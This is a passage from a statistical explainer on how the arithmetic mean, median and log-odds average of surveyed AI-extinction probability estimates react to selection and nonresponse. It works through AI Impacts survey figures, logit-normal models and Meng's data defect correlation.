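# Mean, median and log-odds averages of AI catastrophe estimates when the respondents are a selected group

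## What are the three averages, and why do they disagree about AI catastrophe?

Several surveys have asked researchers, forecasters and the general public how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to wipe out humanity or do damage on a similar scale. The answers range from zero to near certainty. People usually summarize each group's answers with an average. Which kind of average they use matters more here than on most subjects, partly because the answers vary so widely and partly because the respondents may not be typical of the people whose opinion the reader wants to know.

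AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In October 2023 it asked people who had recently published at six leading AI venues what probability they gave to future advances in AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,321 people answered this question. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, so a headline could give the risk as one in twenty or about one in six, depending on the average used.

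Sampling error is too small to explain the gap. The answers have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 23 percentage points, so with 1,321 respondents the standard error of the mean is only about 0.6 points (own calculation). Figures labeled "own calculation" are arithmetic on published numbers or stated assumptions, and no survey reports them.

The next round, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, also shows a gap between the mean and the median. Respondents answered in December 2024, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press article, gives a mean of 18.3% and a median of 10% for the same question.

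### Probabilities, odds and log-odds

Here, a catastrophe estimate is one person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparably severe outcome. Any probability p can also be expressed as odds, p/(1 − p), which is the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it does not. A probability of 20% gives odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are zero at a probability of 50%, fall without limit as the probability approaches 0%, and rise without limit as it approaches 100%.

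Three averages follow from these scales:

- The arithmetic mean is the sum of the probabilities divided by their number.
- The median is the middle estimate when all of them stand in order.
- The log-odds average is the mean of the log-odds, turned back into a probability. Multiplying all the odds together and taking the nth root, where n is the number of people, gives the same result, which is why some writers call it the geometric mean of odds.

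Suppose five people give estimates of 0.01%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90%.

| Estimate | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | −9.21 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | −2.94 |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | −1.39 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | +2.20 |

The five probabilities add up to 116.01%, so their arithmetic mean is 23.2%. The median is 5%. The log-odds add up to −15.94, so their mean is −3.19. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power −3.19 gives odds of 0.041, or roughly 1 to 24, and dividing 0.041 by 1.041 gives a log-odds average of 4.0%. The arithmetic mean is nearly six times the log-odds average, and four of the five people gave an estimate below the arithmetic mean (own calculation).

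### What pulls the averages apart

Each estimate contributes to the arithmetic mean in proportion to its size. The 90% estimate contributes 90 of the 116 points in the sum, more than three quarters. The 0.01% estimate contributes almost nothing, and lowering it to 0.0001% would barely change the mean. Raising it tenfold, to 0.1%, moves the mean from 23.20% to 23.22%.

The log-odds average responds very differently to the same change, rising from 4.0% to 6.1%, because each tenfold step counts about equally on the log-odds scale, however small the probabilities. The steps from 10% to 1%, from 1% to 0.1% and from 0.1% to 0.01% remove 9, 0.9 and 0.09 points of probability, but they measure 2.40, 2.31 and 2.30 in log-odds. The scale is symmetric, so the same holds near certainty. If the person at 90% moves to 99%, the odds go from 9 to 1 up to 99 to 1, and the log-odds average rises from 4.0%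 to 6.2%. The mean rises too, from 23.2% to 25.0% (own calculation).

The median does not change in either case, because it depends only on the order of the estimates. It would still be 5% if the person at 90% dropped to 6%, or if the person at 0.01% rose to 4.9%.

The mean and the log-odds average are close when every estimate lies between 10% and 90%, because log-odds rise almost linearly with probability over that range. Estimates of 10%, 30%, 45%, 60% and 90% have a mean of 47.0%, a log-odds average of 46.8% and a median of 45%. Within this range, the mean and the log-odds average never differ by more than about 7 points, but the median can be much further from both. If three people say 10% and two say 90%, the mean is 42% and the log-odds average 39%, but the median is 10% (own calculation). The median stays near the other two only when the estimates are spread fairly evenly around the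 middle.

The averages can also agree when estimates are low, provided the estimates are close together. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, the AI Impacts question. Their mean was 10.2% and their median 10.0%. Kauk warns that these are not independent judgements and probably echo published surveys. They are still a useful comparison because the models answered the same question as the human researchers but gave estimates that were closer together. The middle 90% of the models' answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, a factor of about five in odds. Among the 1,321 human researchers, the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%.

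Estimates of AI catastrophe often disagree this widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting exercise, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) and 3% among AI experts, and individual answers were much further apart. When estimates span several powers of ten, the three averages give different results.

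### Selection

Surveys often don't reach everyone, or even a fair sample of everyone. If they did, the choice among the three averages would be a matter of statistical preference. Selection is any process that makes a person's presence in the sample depend on their estimate.

Selection can take two forms. Suppose someone stands at the door of a swimming pool on a Tuesday and asks visitors how many days a month they swim. The sample is truncated, meaning that everyone below (or above) a cut-off is missing, because people who never swim aren't there. It is also subject to graded selection, in which the chance of being in the sample rises smoothly with the answer, because a person who comes twenty days a month is twenty times as likely to be there that Tuesday as a person who comes once. Here both raise the average, and interviewing more people at the same door doesn't correct it.

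Selection can enter an AI survey when people join a field, leave it, or decide whether to respond. A student who thinks AI poses no danger of catastrophe has little reason to research how to prevent one. A researcher who thinks the danger is extreme may quit a company that builds AI, and so be missed by a survey of its staff. In 2023, only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took its survey. A survey can overstate or understate the group's concern, depending on whether it misses more of the unworried or the most worried.

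Before a public event at Harvard University about extinction from AI, the audience answered an adapted version of the AI Impacts question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% and a median in the band from 40% to 60%. People who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most, and the paper lists self-selection among the likely reasons the audience's estimates were higher than those of the AI researchers in the 2023 survey. The gap doesn't measure the effect of selection alone, because the paper also lists differences in population and wording, the use of answer bands rather than free numbers, and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys. The audience's mean and median roughly agree, unlike the researchers', as expected when answers centre on the middle of the scale.

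### A model population

To work out how selection changes each average, we need to know every estimate in a population, including those of the people selection would leave out. No survey provides this, but we can use a simple model instead, as long as it resembles real answers.

Under the logit-normal model, people's log-odds (also called logits) follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The curve's midpoint and width determine the whole distribution. The running example has a median of 5%, which is −2.94 in log-odds, and a standard deviation of 2.4 in log-odds. Moving up or down by one standard deviation multiplies or divides the odds by e^2.4, or about 11, so about two thirds of this population hold estimates between 0.5% and 37%.

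The log-odds average of the running example equals its median, 5%, because the bell curve is symmetric. The mean is higher, at 16.1%, because moving one standard deviation up from the middle adds 32 percentage points, while moving one down subtracts fewer than 5. With the same median and a standard deviation of 1 instead of 2.4, the mean would be 7.3% (own calculation). A group's mean estimate can therefore rise when its members disagree more, even if its median stays the same.

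The table compares the running example with the 2023 survey answers. The survey figures come from Grace and colleagues, except for the middle 90%, which Kauk reports from the same data.

| | Running example (own calculation) | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 5% |
| Mean | 16.1% | 16.2% |
| Standard deviation of the probabilities | 23.2 points | 23 points |
| Middle half | 1% to 21%, 20 points wide | 19 points wide |
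| Middle 90% | 0.1% to 73% | 0% to 70% |
| Share who say 10% or more | 38% | 47% |

A model with two adjustable numbers can always match two lines of the table, so its match on the median and the mean is weak evidence for it. Its close match on the next three lines is better evidence that the general shape is right, although these quantities are not independent.

The last line is a clear miss, almost certainly because of heaping, the clustering of answers at round numbers such as 1%, 5% and 10%. A median of 5% means that at least half the respondents answered 5% or less. The peer-reviewed version of Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) reports that 47% answered 10% or more. (One sentence there has "greater than 10%", but the abstract and the chart of these answers include 10% itself.) That leaves at most about 3% of respondents between 5%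 and 10%, compared with 12% of the population in the running example (own calculation).

Heaping can make the median jump when opinion shifts only slightly. In the 2023 survey, a different group of 661 participants estimated the chance that human inability to control advanced AI systems would cause the same outcome. Their mean was 19.4%, about three points higher than for the main question, but their median was 10%, twice as high. The share answering 10% or more was 51%, compared with 47% for the main question, which was just enough to move the median from the heap at 5% to the heap at 10%. In the running example, which has no heaps, a general rise in worry that adds four points to the share at 10% or more raises the median only from 5% to about 6.3%, and one that adds three points to the mean raises it to about 7% (own calculation). The higher answers to the variant are odd, because loss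 of control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause the outcome and so cannot be more likely than all of them together.

The running example also leaves out answers of exactly 0% and 100%, both of which appear in the survey. An answer of 0% has no finite log-odds, so a log-odds average of the real answers depends on how the analyst handles the zeros. For these reasons, the model gives a fair idea of the direction and rough size of an effect but predicts a survey's exact figures poorly.

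### Describing a group and estimating the truth

People use averages of catastrophe estimates either to describe what a group thinks or to estimate how likely the catastrophe is, and they often switch between the two. The second use involves pooling, which means combining several people's probabilities into one that someone is meant to believe or act on.

As a description of the group, the median is the estimate that about half the members are at or below and about half are at or above. The mean is the chance of catastrophe someone should expect if they are going to adopt the estimate of a randomly chosen member, before they know who that is. Neither figure shows how many people are seriously worried; the share who gave 10% or more is more informative about that than any average. Each of these figures can be right or wrong about a definite population, such as everyone who published at the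 six venues. If selection has distorted a figure, the error is the difference between its value for the respondents and its value for that population, which one could in principle find by tracking down the people who did not answer.

Estimating the true probability of catastrophe is harder. Grace and colleagues caution that researchers' predictions are not a reliable guide to it, because the researchers are experts in AI, not forecasting, and because small changes in wording change their answers. They add that averages of many noisy predictions have been fairly accurate in other fields, but leave open how informative these predictions are. Forecasters also disagree about which average is best for pooling predictions.

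A panel of people who have studied a question closely might be a better guide than a representative sample of the profession, even though the panel is a selected group. It might also be a worse one, if its members studied the question because they were already worried. In the 2023 survey, participants who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median extinction estimate of 9%, against 5% for those who had thought about it little. Grace and colleagues, discussing a similar pattern in another of their questions, remark that thinking about a topic presumably improves predictions about it, but that people may also think about it a great deal because they are already concerned. The 9% deserves more weight than the 5% if thinking improves the estimates, but if concern came first, the higher figure partly reflects who chose to think about the subject. The survey cannot separate these two explanations.

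## How does each average move when the lowest or highest estimates are missing?

The five people from earlier gave estimates of 0.01%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90%. If the person at 0.01% doesn't answer the survey, the arithmetic mean rises from 23.2% to 29.0%, the median from 5% to 12.5%, and the log-odds average from 4.0% to 15.7%. If the person at 90% is the one who doesn't answer, the mean falls to 6.5%, the median to 3%, and the log-odds average to 1.1% (own calculation).

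The mean therefore rose by only a quarter without the lowest estimate but fell by almost three quarters without the highest. The log-odds average changed by a factor of about four in both cases. Five people are too few to support a general rule, but the same pattern appears in the running example (median 5%, standard deviation 2.4 in log-odds), where we can remove a share of people from either end and calculate each average exactly.

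### Removing people from the bottom

Suppose the people with the lowest estimates are missing, and let q be their share of the population. In the running example, q = 0.1 means that everyone whose estimate is below 0.24% (about 1 in 400) is missing.

The median is the easiest to follow. A fraction 1 − q of the people remain, and half of them lie between the cut-off and the new middle person. The new middle person therefore stands at this position in the old order:

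q + (1 − q)/2 = (1 + q)/2

With a tenth missing, this is 0.55, so the new median is the estimate that 55% of the original population fell below. This rule holds for any population, but we need the normal distribution to convert the position into a probability. A point with 55% of a normal distribution below it lies 0.126 standard deviations above the middle. Multiplying by the standard deviation of 2.4 gives 0.302, and adding that to the original median of −2.944 in log-odds gives −2.643, or a probability of 6.6%.

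The log-odds average depends on how far away the missing people were, as well as how many there were. Write μ for the mean of the original log-odds and σ for their standard deviation. Let a be the cut-off measured in standard deviations from the middle, φ(a) the height of the standard bell curve at that point, and Φ(a) the share of the curve below it, so that Φ(a) = q. The mean log-odds of the people who remain are:

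μ + σφ(a)/(1 − Φ(a))

The formula follows from the slope of the bell curve, which is −zφ(z) at any point z. Adding up zφ(z) over everyone above the cut-off a therefore gives φ(a). Dividing by the share of people who remain, 1 − Φ(a), gives their average in standard deviations, and multiplying by σ converts it to log-odds.

When the lowest tenth of estimates is missing, the mean log-odds rise from −2.944 to −2.476, which raises the corresponding probability from 5% to 7.8% (own calculation). The cutoff a is −1.282, so φ(a) is 0.1755 and 1 − Φ(a) is 0.9. Multiplying their ratio, 0.195, by the standard deviation of 2.4 gives the increase of 0.468.

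The arithmetic mean has no formula of this kind. It is the integral

1/(1 − q) × ∫ φ(z)/(1 + e^(−μ−σz)) dz, taken from a upwards,

which multiplies the probability held at each point of the curve by the density of people there and adds up the results. Even with nobody missing, Pirjol (2026), in *The logistic-normal integral and the moments of the logistic-normal distribution*, notes that the integral has no closed form, so the usual approach is to calculate it numerically. The simplest method cuts the curve into narrow strips of equal width and adds them up. It is remarkably precise for the whole curve. Pirjol gives an error of at most 10^−42 for a closely related integral, with strips 0.1 wide, whenever the variance is above 1, and the running example has a variance of 5.76. A cut-off spoils some of this precision, because the sum then ends abruptly at a point where the curve is still high,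 so a truncated population needs finer strips or a better rule.

For the whole running example, the strips give a mean of 16.10%. An infinite series from earlier work by Holmes and Schofield gives the same figure (own calculation). *Inferential applications of the moments of the logit-normal distribution* (Holmes, Arps and Reale, 2026) reproduces the series and warns that it breaks down numerically when μ is very large compared with σ², but here the ratio is only about one half.

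If we order the population by estimate and divide it into quarters, the lowest quarter contributes 0.1 of the mean's 16.1 percentage points, the second 0.6, the third 2.8 and the highest 12.6. The lowest tenth contributes only 0.01 points, since its members' average estimate is 0.11%. Removing them barely changes the total, but we then divide it among 10% fewer people, so the mean rises to 16.09/0.9 = 17.9%.

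### Three cases

The same steps give the averages when the lowest half or the highest tenth is missing. Because the bell curve is symmetric, we can use the same formulas with the signs reversed when people are missing from the top. The median moves to the old position (1 − q)/2, and the mean log-odds fall by as much as the same loss from the bottom would have raised them.

| Who is missing (own calculation) | Arithmetic mean | Median | Log-odds average |
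|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 16.1% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Lowest tenth (below 0.24%) | 17.9% | 6.6% | 7.8% |
| Lowest half (below 5%) | 30.7% | 21.0% | 26.3% |
| Highest tenth (above 53%) | 9.7% | 3.7% | 3.2% |

When the lowest half is missing, the mean a little less than doubles. The median is more than four times as high as before, and the log-odds average more than five times. A reader who saw only the remaining half would find all three averages between 21% and 31% and might conclude that the choice between them hardly mattered. In the full population, the mean was more than three times as high as the other two. (Ratios are only one way to measure a change, and the ranking of the three averages depends partly on that choice.)

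The log-odds average moves further than the median in every row. When someone below the middle drops out, the median shifts by half a place in the order, however low that person's estimate was. The log-odds average shifts more the further the estimate was from the centre, and on this scale that distance can be very large. In the running example, the lowest tenth have mean log-odds 4.2 below the centre, or odds about 67 times smaller than the median person's (own calculation).

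If a survey reached only the most worried tenth of the population, its mean would be 74%, its median 73% and its log-odds average 78%. A reader could not infer the original 5% from any of these averages.

### The ceiling on the mean

When low estimates are missing, the arithmetic mean rises only modestly. This is true for any set of probabilities, not just for the bell curve, and the proof takes a few lines.

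Call the mean of the whole population M, the mean of the people who remain R, and the mean of the people who are missing X. The whole is a weighted average of its parts:

M = (1 − q)R + qX

A probability can't be negative, so X is at least zero and so is qX. Dropping that term can only make the right-hand side smaller, which leaves M ≥ (1 − q)R. Dividing by 1 − q gives:

R ≤ M/(1 − q)

If a tenth of the people are missing, the mean of the rest is at most 1.11 times the mean of everyone. If half are missing, it is at most twice as high. The mean reaches this ceiling only if every missing person would have answered zero. In the running example, the lowest tenth gave estimates very close to zero, so the mean of the rest, 17.88%, is just under the ceiling of 17.89%. With the lowest half missing, the mean is 30.7% and the ceiling is 32.2%. The gap is larger because some of the missing people gave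 estimates between 1% and 5% (own calculation).

The ceiling holds however a fraction q of the people goes missing, because the proof doesn't assume that they had the lowest estimates. For a given population we can be more exact, because removing the lowest estimates raises the mean more than removing any other group of the same size. If anyone who stays has a lower estimate than someone who left, swapping the two raises the mean. Risk analysts call the mean of the largest 1 − q share the conditional value at risk, and Mansouri (2026) uses it in *Fisher-Glass Learning* to test how image classifiers perform in their worst conditions. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026), a paper on AI agents, gives the general inequality that a subgroup making up at least a given share of a population can't have a higher mean than the top share of that size. So if half of the people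 in the running example are missing, for whatever reason, the mean of the rest can't exceed 30.7%.

The median has no such limit. Suppose 51 of 100 people say 0.01% and the other 49 say 50%. The median is 0.01%. If three of the 51 are missing, the people at 50% outnumber the others 49 to 48, and the median rises to 50%, which is 5,000 times as high. The mean rises from 24.5% to 25.3%.

There is no limit either to the factor by which the log-odds average can rise when one low estimate is missing. If nine people say 10% and a tenth says one in a billion, the log-odds average is 1.7%, and it rises to 10% when the tenth person leaves. If that person had said one in a trillion, it would have risen from 0.87%. The factor grows as the tenth estimate shrinks, and an answer of exactly zero is the limiting case. In both examples the mean rises from 9% to 10%, which is the largest proportional increase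 possible when one person in ten leaves (own calculation).

The ceiling can also be used in reverse, to limit the mean of the whole population. If the sample's mean is R and a share q of the population is missing from it, the population's mean is at least (1 − q)R. It is at most (1 − q)R + q, which would require every missing person to be certain of catastrophe. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 15% of the people contacted took part and their mean was 16.2%, so the mean of everyone contacted is between 2.4% and 87.4% (own calculation). The range is so wide because 85% of the people are missing. The median of everyone contacted could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, because the missing people are a majority. According to the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran tried limits of this kind in 1953 for surveys with missing answers and gave them up because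 they were often too cautious to be useful.

### Losing a few high estimates

The mean has much less protection against losses from the top. Rearranging the weighted average above shows why:

R − M = q/(1 − q) × (M − X)

The mean moves in proportion to the gap between the old mean and the mean of the missing estimates. In the running example, the old mean is 16.1%, so missing low estimates can be at most 16.1 points below it, while missing high estimates can be up to 83.9 points above it.

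Of the three averages, the arithmetic mean rises least in proportion when low estimates are missing and falls most when high ones are. In the running example, the top tenth of respondents have a mean estimate of 74.2% and contribute 7.4 points, or 46%, of the overall mean of 16.1%. Losing them multiplies the mean by 0.60, the log-odds average by 0.64 and the median by 0.75. If the upper half is missing, the mean falls to 1.5%, the median to 1.0% and the log-odds average to 0.8% (own calculation).

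Losing only the top 1% of estimates, which few survey organizers would notice, lowers the mean from 16.1% to 15.3% and the median from 5.0% to 4.9%. Losing the bottom 1% raises the mean only to 16.3%. About five people would have to be missing from the bottom to offset the effect on the mean of each person missing from the very top (own calculation).

We can test this on real answers without assuming a bell curve. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues also asked participants to suppose that machines will one day be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Participants then divided 100% among possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". They gave the extremely bad outcome a mean of 9.0% and a median of 5%. One participant in ten gave it at least 25%, 38% of participants gave it at least 10%, and 57.8% gave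 it at least 5%.

These published shares let us estimate limits for the mean without the top tenth. Each person in that group gave 25% or more, so they contribute at least 2.5 of the 9.0 points. The rest contribute at least 3.8 points, because 28% of all participants gave between 10% and 25% and about another 20% gave between 5% and 10%. The mean without the top tenth would therefore be between about 4.2% and 7.2%, while losing the lowest tenth could raise it to 10.0% at most (own calculation). These limits are approximate because "one in ten" is a rounded figure. But the mean would fall by at least 1.8 points without the top tenth and rise by at most 1.0 without the lowest tenth, so the real answers show the same asymmetry as the running example.

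The asymmetry arises because this group's mean is low, not because the mean is always more sensitive to missing high estimates. In a group with a mean of 84%, the doubters' estimates would be farther from the mean, so losing a few doubters would move it more than losing a few people who were nearly certain.

### Other medians and other spreads

The size of these effects depends on the population's median, so it would differ in populations unlike the running example. The next table shows the effect of removing the lowest half of the estimates from three populations with different medians but the same standard deviation, 2.4 in log-odds.

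| Original median (own calculation) | Arithmetic mean | Median | Log-odds average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.2% to 12.2% (×1.95) | 1% to 4.9% (×4.9) | 1% to 6.4% (×6.4) |
| 5% | 16.1% to 30.7% (×1.91) | 5% to 21.0% (×4.2) | 5% to 26.3% (×5.3) |
| 50% | 50% to 80.5% (×1.61) | 50% to 83.5% (×1.67) | 50% to 87.2% (×1.74) |

In every row, losing the lowest half of the estimates adds 1.62 to the log-odds of the median and 1.91 to the mean log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 5.0 and 6.8 respectively. A small probability is nearly equal to its odds, so it grows by almost the same factor. A probability near 50% grows by a smaller factor, and one that starts at 50% can at most double. For example, when the odds of a 50% median rise from 1:1 to 5:1, the probability rises only to 83.5%.

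The mean moves almost identically in the top two rows because it is close to its ceiling of 2 in both. It falls well short of that ceiling in the bottom row because the missing half had a mean of 19.5%, a sizeable part of the total. The three averages barely differ in that row. The audience at the Harvard event, where the mean was about 50%, resembles this last population in its centre, though not necessarily in its spread. For such a group, the result depends much more on how many sceptics are missing than on which average the organizers choose.

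The spread of the estimates matters as much as their position. If the standard deviation is 1 instead of 2.4 and the median is still 5%, losing the lowest half takes the median to 9.4%, the log-odds average to 10.5%, and the mean from 7.3% to 11.9% (own calculation). Each average roughly doubles or rises by less, because the remaining estimates are closer to the missing ones. In both formulas, the shift in log-odds is σ times a number that depends only on q, so for a given q, a wide enough spread can multiply the odds for either average by any amount.

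### Missing people at both ends

In practice a panel may lose people from both ends at once. If a fraction q is missing from the bottom and a fraction r from the top, the new median is at the old position (1 + q − r)/2. With cut-offs at a and b, again in standard deviations, the mean log-odds become:

μ + σ(φ(a) − φ(b))/(Φ(b) − Φ(a))

When the two losses are equal, the median stays at the halfway point of the original population, whatever that population is. The log-odds average also stays the same if the original log-odds were symmetric, as in the running example, because φ(a) and φ(b) are then equal and cancel.

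When the lowest tenth and the highest tenth are both missing, the arithmetic mean falls from 16.1% to 10.8%, while the median and the log-odds average stay at 5%. The mean falls because the top tenth lies much further above it than the bottom tenth lies below it, so the missing fifth has a mean estimate of 37%. If only the middle half of the population remains, the mean is 6.8% (own calculation). The mean approaches the median as equal losses at both ends get larger. Statisticians sometimes trim a sample this way on purpose, to stop a few extreme values from dominating the result. In a population centred on 50%, the losses also balance on the probability scale, so all three averages stay at 50%.

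Unequal losses can have the opposite result, leaving the mean unchanged while the median and log-odds average move. In the running example, losing only the highest tenth of estimates lowers the mean from 16.1% to 9.7%. Losing the lowest 38% as well brings it back to 16.1%. Someone comparing only the means would see no change, although nearly half the estimates are missing. The median rises from 5% to 11%, and the log-odds average from 5% to 12% (own calculation).

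## Which average exaggerates selection, and which hides it?

Leaving out the lowest half of the estimates in the running example multiplies the arithmetic mean by 1.9, the median by 4.2 and the log-odds average by 5.3. By these ratios, the mean hides selection and the log-odds average exaggerates it. In percentage points, however, the three averages rise by 14.6, 16.0 and 21.3, so the mean and the median increase by almost the same amount.

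Even the order of the averages changes in some populations. The table also includes a population with a median of 1% and the same standard deviation of 2.4 in log-odds.

| Rise when the lowest half is missing (own calculation) | Arithmetic mean | Median | Log-odds average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median 5%, as a ratio | ×1.9 | ×4.2 | ×5.3 |
| Median 5%, in percentage points | +14.6 | +16.0 | +21.3 |
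| Median 5%, in log-odds | +0.8 | +1.6 | +1.9 |
| Median 1%, as a ratio | ×2.0 | ×4.9 | ×6.4 |
| Median 1%, in percentage points | +6.0 | +3.9 | +5.4 |
| Median 1%, in log-odds | +0.7 | +1.6 | +1.9 |

In the population with a median of 1%, selection changes the mean least as a ratio but most in percentage points. Nearly doubling the mean from 6.2% adds more points than multiplying the 1% median by almost five.

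### Which scale suits which purpose

Percentage points are a suitable measure of error when the estimate is used to calculate an expected loss. An expected loss is the probability of the catastrophe multiplied by the size of the loss, so overestimating the probability by six points adds 6% of the total loss to the result, whether the correct probability is 1% or 40%. In the population with a median of 1%, someone who budgets for prevention in proportion to the expected loss would overspend more by relying on the truncated sample's mean than on its median.

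Ratios suit claims such as "this group is five times as worried as that one". If a specialist group consists of exactly the more worried half of a profession like the one in the running example, its median is 4.2 times the profession's median and its mean is 1.9 times the profession's mean, even though nobody has changed their mind. A reader who sees a ratio of four between two medians, or of two between two means, should therefore ask how much of it selection could produce.

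A weakness of ratios is that they depend on which outcome one counts. In the running example, when the lowest half is missing, the mean probability of avoiding a catastrophe falls from 83.9% to 69.3%, a relative loss of 17.4%, and the median falls from 95% to 79.0%, a relative loss of 16.8% (own calculation). By this measure, the median moves slightly less than the mean. Changes in percentage points and log-odds are the same size for either outcome.

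Log-odds suit questions about the strength of evidence. By Bayes' theorem, new evidence multiplies the odds of catastrophe by the probability of seeing that evidence if catastrophe is coming, divided by the probability of seeing it if catastrophe is not coming. The truncated sample's median has five times the odds of the full population's, so a reader who adopts it updates as much as they would on evidence that is five times as likely when catastrophe is coming as when it is not. The factor is 6.8 for the log-odds average and 2.3 for the mean (own calculation).

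An average that selection barely moves stays close to the full group's value, which helps a reader who has only the selected sample. But it also makes selection harder to detect. Two samples of the same profession can have similar means even if one lacks many people with low estimates, and comparing their medians is more likely to reveal this.

### The error is a covariance

Both the mean and the log-odds average come from averaging a quantity over people, and for any such average a short identity gives the selection error. Let g be the quantity, s a person's chance of being in the sample, and E the average over the whole population. People with twice the chance of inclusion appear twice as often, so the average of g in a large sample is E[gs]/E[s]. Subtracting the population average leaves:

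E[gs]/E[s] − E[g] = (E[gs] − E[g]E[s])/E[s]

= Cov(g, s)/E[s]

The covariance Cov(g, s) is positive when people with a higher g tend to be more likely to be included. If g and s have no linear relationship, the covariance is zero and the average has no selection error.

To illustrate the identity, suppose the five estimates from the start (0.01%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90%) come from five equally large groups, whose members have a 10%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 30% chance of inclusion, respectively. The average chance of inclusion, E[s], is 20%.

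- With g as the probability, the covariance is 0.0218. Dividing by 0.2 gives an error of 0.109, so the mean rises by 10.9 points, from 23.2% to 34.1%.
- With g as the log-odds, the covariance is 0.292 and the error 1.46. The mean log-odds rise from −3.19 to −1.73, which takes the log-odds average from 4.0% to 15.1% (own calculation).

Truncation is the special case where s is 0 on one side of the cut-off and the same for everyone on the other. The identity also explains why the mean stayed at 16.1% when the running example lost its highest tenth and lowest 38% of estimates. The losses at the two ends cancel in the covariance between s and probability, but not in the covariance between s and log-odds, where the missing low estimates count for more.

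*Dealing with nonresponse in survey sampling* (2012) credits Bethlehem with showing in 1988 that non-response bias depends on the covariance between people's answers and their chances of responding. It names interest in the survey's topic as a characteristic that can account for part of that covariance. If researchers respond to an AI survey because the subject interests them, and interested researchers also happen to be more worried, then organizers who measure interest can correct some of the error. But if worry itself makes people respond, that correction leaves much of the error in place.

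### Meng's three factors

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng rewrote the covariance in a form that separates the causes of the error. As Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed, the difference between a sample average and a population average is exactly:

ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population in the sample, σ is the standard deviation of g in the population, and ρ is the correlation between g and a marker that equals 1 for people in the sample and 0 for everyone else. Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation. The formula follows from the identity above if the marker replaces s. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the marker's standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)), so dividing by f gives the factor √((1 − f)/f). Using the marker instead of the chance of inclusion makes the result exact for the sample actually obtained,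 however small.

Losing the lowest half makes f equal to 0.5 and the square root equal to 1, so the error is ρσ. In the running example, σ is 23.2 points for probabilities and 2.4 for log-odds. Dividing the errors by these figures gives a correlation of 0.63 on the probability scale and 0.80 on the log-odds scale (own calculation), even though the same people are missing in both cases. Meng stresses that the quality of a dataset depends on the quantity being averaged and on the method of analysis, including whether the analyst takes an average or a median.

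Even a small correlation between researchers' estimates and whether they are in the sample can bias the mean noticeably. In a field of 10,000 researchers with the running example's spread of estimates and a correlation of 0.05, the sample mean is 1.2 points too high if half the field is in the sample, and 3.5 points too high if only a tenth is. In both cases the error is five times the standard error of a simple random sample of the same size (own calculation). By Meng's formula, this multiple equals ρ√(N − 1), where ρ is the correlation and N is the size of the population, so it grows with the population if the correlation stays the same. For the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between being in a large survey and planning to vote for Donald Trump. That correlation was enough to make the answers of 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people,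 no more accurate than a simple random sample of about 400.

Meng could calculate this correlation only because the election revealed the true vote. Nobody can estimate it from the sample alone, since everyone in the sample has a marker of 1. Past elections do suggest plausible values for later ones. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) found correlations of −0.0030 for Trump voters and +0.0013 for Harris voters in a 2024 poll, after correcting for turnout. Surveys of AI researchers have no comparable event that later reveals the views of the people who did not answer.

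The formula also leaves out every error that does not come from who is in the sample. *Big data, big problems* (2021) makes this objection to applying it to surveys, and argues that no single number can show whether a survey suits every purpose. Meng partly agrees, since he applies the formula only where the recorded answers can be trusted. That condition matters for catastrophe estimates because small changes in wording alter them, so two surveys could differ by several points even if the same people were missing from both.

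### Why the median needs the density

The median is not the average of any quantity, so neither identity applies to it directly. Meng says that finding a similar measure of data quality for estimates other than averages is an open problem. A two-step approach gets around this.

Let g equal 1 for people at or below the old median and 0 for everyone else. The average of g is the share of people at or below the old median, and the covariance identity gives the error in that share. If the lowest tenth is missing, 40 of every 100 people in the original population remain at or below the old median and 50 remain above it, so the share falls from 50% to 44.4%.

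The median must now rise past another 5.6% of the sample, and it rises further when fewer answers lie near the middle. In the running example with its lowest tenth missing, a step of 0.1 in log-odds near the median passes about 1.85% of respondents. Passing 5.6% therefore takes a step of about 0.30, which raises the median from 5% to 6.6%, matching the exact calculation. If the standard deviation were 1 instead of 2.4, the answers would be closer together and the same loss would raise the median only to 5.6% (own calculation).

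Heaping makes the density of real answers uneven, which is why their median can jump from one round number to the next.

### Graded selection

So far, most of the missing people have been on one side of a sharp cut-off. In practice, worry is more likely to raise the chance of inclusion gradually. A convenient model makes that chance proportional to the odds a person gives to catastrophe, raised to the power λ, or equivalently to exp(λ × log-odds). When λ is 0, everyone has the same chance. When λ is 0.1, a person who gives ten times the odds is 10^0.1, or about 1.26, times as likely to be in the sample.

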